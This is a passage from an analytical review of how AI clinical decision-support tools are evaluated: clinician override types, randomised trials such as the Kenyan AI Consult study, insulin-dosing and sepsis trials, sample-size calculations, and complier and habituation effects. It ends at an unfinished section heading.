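Many decision-support systems log how clinicians respond. *Learning from Disagreement* cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. An override alone is not evidence that the clinician was careless or that the software is bad, though people often interpret rates like these that way. Knowing whether an override was a mistake requires estimating what would have happened to the patient under the treatment the clinician rejected.

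Recording clinicians' reasons helps, though less than it seems to. Nurses could answer a COMPOSER alert with "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". They chose the last answer more than half the time and closed only 5.9% of alerts without an answer. Boussina and colleagues found that, among patients with sepsis, antibiotics came 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse gave no answer, and they see this as a plausible way for the alert to save lives. But antibiotics also came 19 hours sooner when the nurse said that treatment or tests were already in progress. The alert can hardly have caused that difference, so the answers probably reflect how obvious the infection was.

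The same analysis includes only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so every response of "no infection suspected" looks like an error. Most COMPOSER alerts were probably false alarms, and for those patients the response would often have been right. A hospital that reviews overrides only after a bad outcome will misjudge its clinicians in the same way.

*Learning from Disagreement*, by staff at the company Altitude, divides overrides into five types. Most of its examples concern an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure.

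| Type | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says they have not been taking their medicines, and the chart doesn't show it | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because of a high potassium level | The system's estimate of the treatment's value |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing in the recommendation |
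| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The support the clinician receives |

Only the judgement type of deviation is direct evidence about the recommendation, and even then the clinician may be wrong. The log does not record the type, so the developer has to infer it from patterns across many decisions. Asking clinicians to choose from a menu of reasons would not reliably identify it, because a clinician who lacks confidence may select "specialist referral needed" instead.

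Mistaking one type of override for another can make the system worse. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that treated their overrides as evidence against the drug would stop recommending a treatment that helps patients. Acceptances can also mislead, because a clinician who accepts 95% of all recommendations provides almost no evidence that any one of them is right.

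The paper therefore proposes giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. Let V(a) be the value of the clinician's own choice and V(r) the value of the recommendation. The probability that the clinician prefers their own choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(a) − V(r)])),

where β increases with skill. If the clinician's choice is better by one unit, someone with a β of 3 will prefer it 95% of the time, and someone with a β of 0.5 only 62% of the time. The system can therefore learn more from the first person's override.

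The system has to estimate skill and treatment value from the same decisions, so a doctor who often overrides because patients tell her things that are missing from the chart could look unskilled. Later outcomes can help distinguish her from an unskilled doctor, but using them brings back the confounding of a responder comparison. The paper reports no test of the method and describes validation as under way.

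It also makes the value of a treatment depend on how the clinic is paid, on the reasoning that a clinic paid per visit gains from a referral, while one paid for results gains from starting the drug promptly. Payment helps explain why clinicians override the system's recommendations. But if it also affects which recommendation the system treats as best, two patients with the same illness could get different advice because their clinics have different contracts.

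## Randomised trials with patient outcomes, and what they cost

In a before-and-after study or a responder comparison, something other than the advice may explain the result. Randomising who sees the advice removes most of this doubt. But few trials of treatment advice have measured patients' outcomes, partly because a worthwhile effect can be too small to detect without tens of thousands of patients.

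### What a trial of advice measures

A trial that randomises who sees the advice measures the value when offered minus the value of current care. Statisticians call this difference the intention-to-treat effect because they compare the groups as randomised, whether or not anyone followed the advice. It therefore includes the effects of overrides, advice adaptation and inattention.

A trial's result depends on both the clinicians and the software. In the earlier example of doctors who each followed 60 of 100 recommendations, a trial would find a gain of 9.0 percentage points among those who rejected most of the wrong advice, but only 0.6 points among those who accepted most of it. So a trial that finds no benefit doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Researchers need further assumptions to estimate the effect on the patients whose treatment changed because of the advice.

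### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

The simplest design randomises patients, so the same doctor sees the tool's advice for some and not for others. But a doctor who learns something from the advice may use it on control patients. This is called contamination, and it makes the tool look less useful than it is.

Randomising clinicians reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because colleagues talk to each other. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the study of AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya, quotes a clinician who noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole hospitals prevents most contamination.

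Larger units make a trial less powerful. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less new information. The number of patients a trial needs rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician or hospital, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians or hospitals. A later trial of AI Consult assumed a design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056. With the same ρ and 280 patients per hospital, the design effect would be 2.6.

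A group of k clinicians can never provide more information than k/ρ independent patients, however many patients each clinician sees, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients who share a clinician. For 50 clinicians in each arm of the Kenyan trial, the limit is about 8,900 independent patients per arm.

Whether randomising clinicians is worthwhile depends on how much contamination it prevents. If control patients receive 18% of the benefit, the measured effect shrinks to 82% of its true size, and a trial that randomises patients needs about 1.5 times as many of them (1/0.82²). With less contamination than that, it would need fewer patients than a trial that randomises clinicians and has a design effect of 1.5. But contamination would still make it underestimate the benefit, whereas a design effect only makes the estimate less precise.

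### AI Consult in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, giving AI Consult to 52 of them. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of these patients.

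The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two physicians reviewed each reported event. The patients, research assistants and reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool.

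Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw odds ratio was 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool. The main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, gave a ratio of 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but a likely cause is that the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI patients also had higher failure rates, the raw comparison would blame the tool for differences between clinics. An invented example shows how this works:

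| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics with high failure rates | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinics with low failure rates | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| All clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The tool does better in both kinds of clinic but worse overall, because two-thirds of its patients attend clinics with high failure rates. Adjusting for clinic largely removes this distortion. Adjusting for clinician also keeps one clinician with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

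In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted estimate is the better guide. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5, which lies just outside the confidence interval. A smaller benefit, or none, remains possible. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, although the control group's rate of 2.0% was what they had planned for.

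### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The researchers also asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so they did not fully follow the advice in at least 521 of the unjustified cases. This suggests the tool could have done more for patients if clinicians had followed it more closely. But the panel worked from records, and some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

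The trial's "per-protocol" analysis excluded patients whose clinician was in a different group from the one originally recorded. This removed 33 control patients and nobody from the AI group, and the odds ratio remained 0.77. A clinician who ignored every alert still counted as following the protocol, so the analysis does not estimate the effect of following the advice.

Contamination may have hidden some of the benefit. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, but this affected only 45 visits. Control clinicians' previous experience with the tool may matter more. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and 57 of Penda's 106 participating clinicians had used AI Consult in that study. Unless the new randomisation kept the old groups, about half of the control clinicians had probably used the tool until shortly before the trial and may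 have continued to apply what they had learned.

### Fewer errors, but similar recovery

The earlier study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. It is described in the paper as a quality improvement study, but according to a footnote, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool, so it was a randomised comparison. It balanced the groups within clinics better than the later trial did.

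Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together, these figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

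Patients' recovery changed much less. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only 39% of patients answered, so the comparison is weak. But if physicians find treatment errors in half of all visits and only about 4% of patients fail to improve, most of these errors can't have much effect on short-term recovery. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the later trial, makes a similar point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. He says many primary care patients have conditions that get better without treatment, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may hardly change outcomes.

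Some of the reduction in errors may also come from better notes rather than better care. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote more. In the later trial, reviewers were also more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in antibiotic use for fever, incorrect malaria prescriptions or starting treatment for high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

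The two studies also differed in how the tool was introduced and who funded them. In the first month of the earlier study, before Penda began coaching clinicians and tracking their responses, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. OpenAI, which makes the model used by AI Consult, funded the earlier study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

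### Insulin doses that doctors usually accept

Doctors have been much more willing to accept AI advice on insulin. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, then tested it in patients. They trained it both to improve blood glucose and to stay close to the doses doctors had given. On average, its doses differed from the doctors' by only 1.1 units. Its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than that of the alternatives they tested.

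The researchers then used RL-DITR to treat 16 patients for up to five days. Doctors were willing to use the system, adopting 90.2% of its recommendations, and average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. But the trial had no control group, so it could not show whether patients did better with the system. The patients were in hospital specifically to bring their glucose under control, and when planning the trial, Wang and colleagues had assumed that ordinary dose adjustment by clinicians would lower it by the same 2.5 mmol/L. No patient had a dangerously low glucose level that required treatment, but with 16 patients the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

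*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a related system, iNCDSS, in 149 patients at three hospitals in Shanghai. For five days, patients received insulin doses either recommended by the AI and confirmed by a physician, or chosen by senior endocrinologists. Physicians adopted 752 of the AI's 760 recommendations (98.9%).

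Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "noninferior" if the interval ruled out a disadvantage of more than 6 points. It did, but the interval also included zero, so the trial did not show that the AI was better.

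With so few deviations, the system's value when offered is nearly the same as its value if always followed. This may not hold on other wards, because the trial left out patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery, for whom doctors may have more reason to change a dose. The control group received better care than many hospitals can provide, since three endocrinologists with more than 10 years' experience chose the doses. An average ward might gain more from the system, but the trial did not measure that.

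A small trial was enough because every patient contributed days of continuous glucose readings. Ying and colleagues expected time in range to vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 points. For 80% power, the number needed per arm was

2 × 7.85 × 12²/6² = 63,

or about 142 patients in all after allowing for dropouts. Few treatment decisions have an outcome that responds within hours and is so easy to measure. Even here, five days of better glucose readings would be only indirect evidence of fewer complications.

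### Sepsis and stroke

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California San Diego, home of the COMPOSER alert. The trial randomised 66 emergency physicians, who treated 301 patients with sepsis. The AI read each patient's record at discharge and checked whether care had met SEP-1, a 63-step federal quality measure. It gave no advice at the bedside. Physicians in the AI group were then emailed the result, with advice on what to improve if they had failed. Control physicians received feedback only on the few cases the hospitals reported to the government, usually three or four months later.

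Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients in the AI group and 70.1% in the control group, an estimated difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of the gain came from the requirement to give 30 ml of fluid per kilogram or record a reason for giving less. Physicians missed it in 1.7% of cases with feedback and 13.2% without. The amount of fluid patients received did not differ significantly between the groups, so physicians may just have become better at recording their reasons.

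Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the arms, but the trial was far too small to show whether feedback affects mortality. With 150 patients per arm and 20% mortality in the control arm, a trial would have 80% power only if feedback reduced mortality to about 9%. Compliance isn't a good substitute for survival as an outcome either. A review cited in the paper found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to lower mortality.

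GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a much larger trial in stroke care, did find a benefit for patients. The trial randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 patients (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). The American Heart Association's summary, *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), reports that hospitals with the AI system provided better care and that their patients had significantly fewer new vascular events within three months.

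The trial scored care on established stroke measures, eight at the start of a hospital stay and five at discharge. It is easier to see how advice could improve outcomes when it helps staff deliver treatments already known to work than when it sets a new policy for sepsis doses. The trial is therefore encouraging evidence for decision support, but not for treatment policies learned from past records.

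It is also somewhat unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI. The American Heart Association describes the intervention as "multifaceted", and hospital staff knew which group they were in. NeuroNews, in *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*, adds that differences between hospitals and in care after discharge may have affected the results. Randomising 77 hospitals balances such differences less reliably than randomising thousands of patients.

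The *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* compares a recommendation to start vasopressin at a lower threshold with a recommendation to start at a higher one. It randomises the recommendation rather than the drug, so it can measure the effect of advice that doctors remain free to reject. The trial doesn't involve AI, but its design would suit an AI treatment policy. The trial could also provide randomised evidence on the question OVISS examined using past records.

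The trial has 2,050 participants at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Its registry record, last updated in October 2025, lists it as active but no longer recruiting, with the main data collection due to end in June 2026 and the whole study in November 2027.

A trial with 1,025 patients per arm has 80% power to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 34%. If the recommendation changed treatment for only half the patients, earlier or later vasopressin would have to lower their mortality by 12 percentage points to produce that fall. Few sepsis treatments are likely to have an effect that large.

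### How many patients are enough?

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual approximation for the number of patients per arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive. The table applies the formula to trials like the one in Kenya, with a design effect of 1.5 and 90 patients per clinician.

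| Outcome rate without and with the tool | Patients per arm, ignoring clustering | Patients per arm, with clustering | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 39 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 180 |
| 2.0% and 1.75% | 46,200 | 69,300 | 770 |
| 0.35% and 0.26% | 62,600 | 93,900 | 1,040 |

Suppose AI Consult would reduce treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% if clinicians acted on all its useful advice. Detecting this would take 10,800 patients per arm, even without clustering. If clinicians act on only some of the advice and the benefit halves, the rate falls only to 1.75%, and the trial needs about 46,000 patients per arm. This is roughly four times as many because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. After allowing for clustering, such a trial would need about 1,540 clinicians, and Penda has just over 100.

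The last row roughly matches the rate of deaths and hospital admissions in the Kenyan trial, and assumes the tool prevents a quarter of them. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations by two outside academics, who likewise concluded that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the practical difficulties and resources required.

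A trial can be smaller if it concentrates on patients whose care the tool might change. In the earlier study, Penda ran AI Consult invisibly for control clinicians, so researchers knew which of their patients would have triggered a red alert. Nearly half of control visits had a red alert in the first assessment. If all the benefit came from half of the visits, a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% overall would be a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% in that half. Detecting that larger fall would take 2,300 such visits per arm. Each arm would need 4,600 visits in total to include that many, instead of 10,800.

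This works only while the two groups of red-alert patients remain comparable. Clinicians who had the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before it flagged them, and the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Their remaining red-alert cases may have been harder than those in the control group.

### Money and time

The model was a negligible part of the trial's cost, at about $0.04 per patient, or less than $200 for everyone in the AI group. The labour was in recruiting patients at 16 clinics, phoning thousands of them twice and having physicians review their outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues don't report a total cost.

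The researchers report that antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, a saving larger than the cost of running the model. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the cost of software, training and support. The result is a reason to study savings further, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of them.

Language models could make some of the measurement cheaper. The San Diego researchers cite an estimate that quality reporting took one hospital more than 100,000 hours of work and cost over $5 million a year. Their AI agreed with expert reviewers in 92% of cases. In the earlier Kenyan study, models agreed with physicians' ratings of visits more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But deaths would still be rare even if reviewing records were cheaper, and reviewing records can't replace following up patients who recover or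 get worse at home.

These trials also take a long time. The Kenyan trial enrolled about 113 patients a day. At that rate, enrolling 100,000 would take nearly two and a half years, and analysis and publication would add to that.

| Trial | Patients enrolled | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR feasibility trial | June–October 2022 | September 2023 |
| iNCDSS | October 2021–September 2022 | May 2025 |
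| Sepsis feedback | December 2024–July 2025 | June 2026 |
| AI Consult | April–July 2025 | 2026 (accepted in June) |

GOLDEN BRIDGE II was published in full in March 2026, two years after its 2024 conference presentation. The iNCDSS trial treated each patient for only five days, but its results appeared more than three and a half years after enrolment began. Developers can change a system several times in such a period, so a hospital that reads the results may no longer be able to buy the version the trial tested.

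## Analysing trials when advice is followed selectively and habits change

A hospital deciding whether to switch on an advisory system needs the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between the randomised groups. If the effect is small, the system's developer usually also wants to know whether the recommended treatment does little or clinicians seldom adopted it.

A comparison of patients whose clinicians followed the advice with patients whose clinicians did not is confounded in the same way as one based on past records, because the trial randomised only who saw the advice and clinicians still decided who got the treatment.

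An invented trial shows how badly the analysis can go wrong. Each arm has 1,000 patients, and the AI recommends the same drug for all of them. Without advice, clinicians give the drug to 30% of patients, and 20% of all patients in the arm die. With advice, they give it to 55%, and 18% of the arm die. The table divides the patients by how their clinicians would respond to the advice.

| Patients who would get the drug | Number in each arm | Deaths without advice | Deaths with advice |
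|---|---|---|---|
| With or without advice | 300 | 96 | 96 |
| Only with advice | 250 | 50 | 30 |
| In neither case | 450 | 54 | 54 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 180 |

Giving the drug to more patients prevented 20 deaths, but an analyst who compared treated with untreated patients in the advice arm would conclude that it nearly doubles mortality. In that arm, 126 of the 550 treated patients died (23%), compared with 54 of the 450 untreated patients (12%). The treated group had higher mortality because it included the 300 sickest patients, who would have received the drug even without the advice.

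### The complier effect

Researchers cannot see the rows of this table. A treated patient in the advice arm could belong to the first row or the second. But randomisation makes each row about the same size in both arms, so researchers can work out what happened in the second row, the compliers. Advice changed the treatment of 25% of patients and lowered overall mortality by 2 percentage points. If it helped only by changing treatment, the whole benefit went to that 25%:

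complier effect = (18% − 20%) / (55% − 30%) = −8 percentage points.

The same reasoning gives the compliers' mortality in each arm. The untreated patients in the advice arm all belong to the third row, and 54 of them died. The control arm has 700 untreated patients, from the second and third rows, and 104 of them died. Subtracting the 54 deaths expected in the third row leaves 50 deaths among 250 compliers, or 20%. A similar subtraction among treated patients gives a mortality of 12% for compliers in the advice arm.

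This calculation depends on four assumptions besides randomisation:

- Advice changes the treatment of at least some patients. If it changes very few, the calculation divides by a number close to zero.
- Advice about one patient does not affect the care of another.
- Advice never pushes a clinician away from the recommended treatment. This is monotonicity.
- Advice affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. This is the exclusion restriction.

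A few clinicians who react against the advice can distort the estimate. Suppose instead that the advice leads clinicians to start the drug in 30% of patients, whose mortality falls by 6 points. Other clinicians, annoyed by the advice, withhold the drug from another 5% who would otherwise have received it, and these patients' mortality falls by 4 points. Drug use still rises by 25 points, and overall mortality still falls by 0.30 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 2 points. The formula again gives −8, although the drug lowered mortality by only 6 points among the patients who started it.

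Dividing by 25% also makes the uncertainty four times as large. With 1,000 patients per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.4 to +1.4 points for the intention-to-treat effect and from about −22 to +6 points for the complier effect. If a trial is too small to show that advice helps, it is also too small to show that the drug helps compliers.

The effect also does not apply to everyone. Clinicians declined to treat the remaining 450 patients even when advised to, perhaps for good reasons, and the trial contains no evidence of how those patients would respond to the drug. A developer therefore cannot conclude from the −8 that persuading clinicians to treat them would save 36 more lives.

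### When advice does more than change the treatment

The exclusion restriction is the hardest of these assumptions to defend in clinical practice. A recommendation to start a drug may prompt the clinician to examine the patient again and notice a blocked catheter. Suppose such re-examinations account for half of the 2-point benefit. The drug itself then lowered overall mortality by 1 point, so its effect among compliers is −1/0.25 = −4 points, but the standard calculation would give −2/0.25 = −8 points. The calculation could also underestimate the drug's effect, for example if an alarming recommendation made clinicians neglect another part of the patient's care.

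Advice adaptation causes the same problem. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, some physicians who saw a poor recommendation appear to have chosen a neighbouring plan. If that plan saves a patient, the death rate falls, but the share of patients who received the recommended treatment does not rise. The formula then counts the patient's survival as an effect of the recommended treatment. Researchers could count every change of plan as a response to the advice, but they would then be estimating the average effect of many different changes, which can't be used to judge one drug.

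The assumption is more plausible when advice has fewer ways to influence people. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes a government programme that randomly assigned the use of recommendations for supplying medicines to health facilities. It argues that assignment could affect how much medicine people consumed only through compliance with the recommendations. Assignment raised measured compliance by 0.887, so the complier effect was only about 13% larger than the effect of assignment.

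Clinical tools often advise on too many things for this method to work. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, commented on whole visits, so there is no single treatment whose increase could be the denominator. For systems that recommend different treatments to different patients, Wang and Baiocchi measure whether the clinician agrees with the recommendation instead of whether a particular treatment is used. Their compliers are "yielding" decisions, in which the clinician would have disagreed with the AI without seeing its advice but agrees after seeing it. The result is the average effect, in these decisions, of switching from the clinician's own plan to the AI's. It still requires that the advice affect outcomes only through that switch.

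### Did the advice change the right decisions?

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took a different approach to selective compliance in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Their data come from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people could go free on a signed promise to return or had to deposit cash bail. Court staff calculated a risk assessment for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

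The analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released people on a signed promise in 705 cases with the assessment and 705 without it, or about 75% of each group. But agreement with the assessment's recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the advice seems to have changed some decisions in both directions. Because agreement rose so little, an estimate of the complier effect would have about 18 times as much uncertainty.

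Imai and colleagues instead divide cases by what would happen under each decision. In medicine, some patients would survive only with the drug, some would survive either way and some would die either way. Useful advice should increase treatment in the first group and reduce it in the second. Researchers can't tell which group a patient belongs to, because they see what happens under only one decision. But if the drug never kills anyone, a fall in deaths means clinicians treated more of the patients it could save.

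The size of that increase is much less certain. It equals the 2-point fall in mortality divided by the share of patients the drug could save. In the invented trial, the method bounds this share between 2% and 28%, so advice raised treatment among these patients by somewhere between 7 and 100 percentage points.

To get a single figure, Imai and colleagues have to assume that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. They doubted this in their own data because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family, so they also tested how sensitive the results were to missing information. In medicine, the assumption that treatment never makes the outcome worse is also doubtful, because vasopressors and large volumes of fluid can both kill.

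### Comparing clinicians, clinicians with AI, and AI alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid that assumption by considering only what would have happened without the intervention. Treating a patient who would have survived untreated is a false positive, and not treating a patient who then dies is a false negative. Researchers can count false negatives directly but not false positives, because nobody knows how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

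Randomisation still lets us compare false positives between the arms, because the number of patients who would survive untreated should be about the same in each. In the invented trial, 596 patients survived untreated without advice and 396 with it. With advice, 200 more patients must therefore have received a drug they would have survived without, and these are false positives. Advice also removed 50 false negatives, since deaths among untreated patients fell from 104 to 54. If both kinds of error count equally, advice made decisions worse by 150 errors per 1,000 patients, although it saved 20 lives.

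The two results don't conflict, because the classification is based on whether patients would have died without the drug, not on whether the drug saved them. Treating the 50 compliers who would otherwise have died therefore counts as correct, although 30 of them died anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on the outcomes both with and without the intervention, and they allow the two errors to have different weights. Here the advice scores better only if an unnecessary treatment is given less than a quarter of the weight of a missed death (50/200), which might be reasonable for a cheap drug with few side effects.

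The same trial can only put bounds on how well the AI would perform alone, because its recommendations did not take effect automatically in either arm. In the Wisconsin data, the difficult cases are those in which the algorithm recommended release and the judge required bail, because nobody saw how these people would have behaved if released on a promise. There were 70 such cases among the 948 in which the judge had the assessment, or 7.4%. In each of them either the judge or the algorithm was wrong, so the range of possible differences in their error rates is at most about 15 percentage points wide.

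That range was narrow enough to support some conclusions. The algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily far more often than the judge did, and it had a significantly higher error rate for new violent crime. Showing its recommendations to the judge did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could also test algorithms that were not used in the trial, because they only needed to calculate what each would have recommended. They found that a large language model did worse than the judge.

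Bounds on deaths can be much wider. If clinicians had followed all the AI's recommendations in the invented trial, the 450 patients whose clinicians refused would also have received the drug. Anywhere from none to all of them might have died, so overall mortality would have been between 12.6% and 57.6%. *Triage Score* (2026), which studies the same court setting, obtains single estimates for the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone by assuming that recorded information accounts for any link between decisions and outcomes. The same assumption makes retrospective studies of treatment so doubtful.

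Both frameworks have been applied to one court, so it is less clear how well they would work in hospitals. The judge made a single yes-or-no decision in each case, and the person arrested had no reason to act differently if the judge had seen a score. Treatment with fluids and vasopressors involves many doses over several days, so clinicians have more chances to disagree with the advice, and the advice can affect care in more ways.

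### Four effects of repeated exposure

All these calculations treat a clinician's response as fixed, although it may change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at any given time:

- The global effect compares clinicians who have always had the advice with clinicians who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares clinicians seeing it for the first time with clinicians who have never had it.
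- The habituation effect compares clinicians who have always had it with those seeing it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares clinicians who have just lost the advice with clinicians who have never had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In an earlier example, 63% of patients survived when doctors had no advice and 72% when doctors first used it selectively, so the immediate effect is +9 points. A year later, the doctors followed nearly all the advice and survival was 70.6%, so the habituation effect was −1.4 points and the global effect +7.6. If survival fell to 61% after the hospital switched the system off, the skilling effect would be −2 points, measured from the original 63%.

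A negative habituation effect can mean that clinicians trust the system too much or have stopped paying attention. Combining it with the complier effect helps distinguish the two. In the example, each recommendation differs from what the doctor would have done alone, and the advice has no other effect on care.

| Doctors | Advice followed | Average gain when followed | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
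| At first use | 60% | 15 points | 9.0 points |
| After a year, following almost everything | 95% | 8 points | 7.6 points |
| After a year, following a random fifth | 20% | 8 points | 1.6 points |

In both later groups, doctors no longer choose which advice to follow, so the gain from each followed recommendation has fallen from 15 points to 8. But the first of these groups needs help recognising bad advice, while the second mainly needs a reason to look at the advice again. Wang and Baiocchi also suggest interviewing clinicians, because the same figures can have several causes.

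### Why randomising each decision can mislead

Many trials show advice for a random half of each clinician's cases. This design needs few clinicians and balances the patients well, but each clinician sees advice only half as often as they would in normal use.

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no decisions and clinicians come to rely on it. If they saw its advice on every case, their agreement with it would eventually rise by 20 percentage points beyond the immediate effect. In a trial that shows advice on half the cases, it rises by only 10. Each extra agreement corrects a wrong decision three times out of four and makes a correct one wrong the fourth time, for an average net gain of 0.5 correct decisions. The trial therefore misses 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points of improvement. If the AI were usually wrong, the trial would instead underestimate the harm from growing reliance.

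Alert fatigue has the opposite effect on this estimate. Clinicians who see all the advice encounter an error in 25% of cases, while those in the trial encounter one in 12.5%. If agreement falls by 0.2 points for each additional percentage point of errors, it falls by 5 points in normal use and 2.5 in the trial, so the trial overestimates the benefit by 1.25 points. Clinicians might instead learn to tell good advice from bad. If seeing all the advice made them 20 points more likely to follow correct advice and 20 points less likely to follow incorrect advice, the trial would miss 10 points of improvement.

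These figures come from Wang and Baiocchi's formulas for a long trial, and enrolling more patients would not remove the bias. Their models are deliberately simple. The alert-fatigue model, for example, requires clinicians to learn whether each recommendation was right before the next decision, which seldom happens in intensive care.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raised the same concern about the Wisconsin trial, in which one judge saw the assessment in half of the cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore an assessment that is so often missing, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of full use on decisions. But a judge with limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings might respond more readily when only half of them appear, which would make the trial overestimate that effect.

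Imai and colleagues tested whether the assessment in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that it did. But Raji and Liu point out that the test changed the order of cases but not the share that had an assessment, so it could not detect whether the judge was responding to that share. In simulations based on the court data, Raji and Liu found that giving some judges the assessment more often than others could change the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants, though hardly at all for another. They programmed the simulated judges to respond to how often they received the assessment, so the result shows how large the bias could be but doesn't establish that the real judge behaved this way.

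### The stepped double wedge

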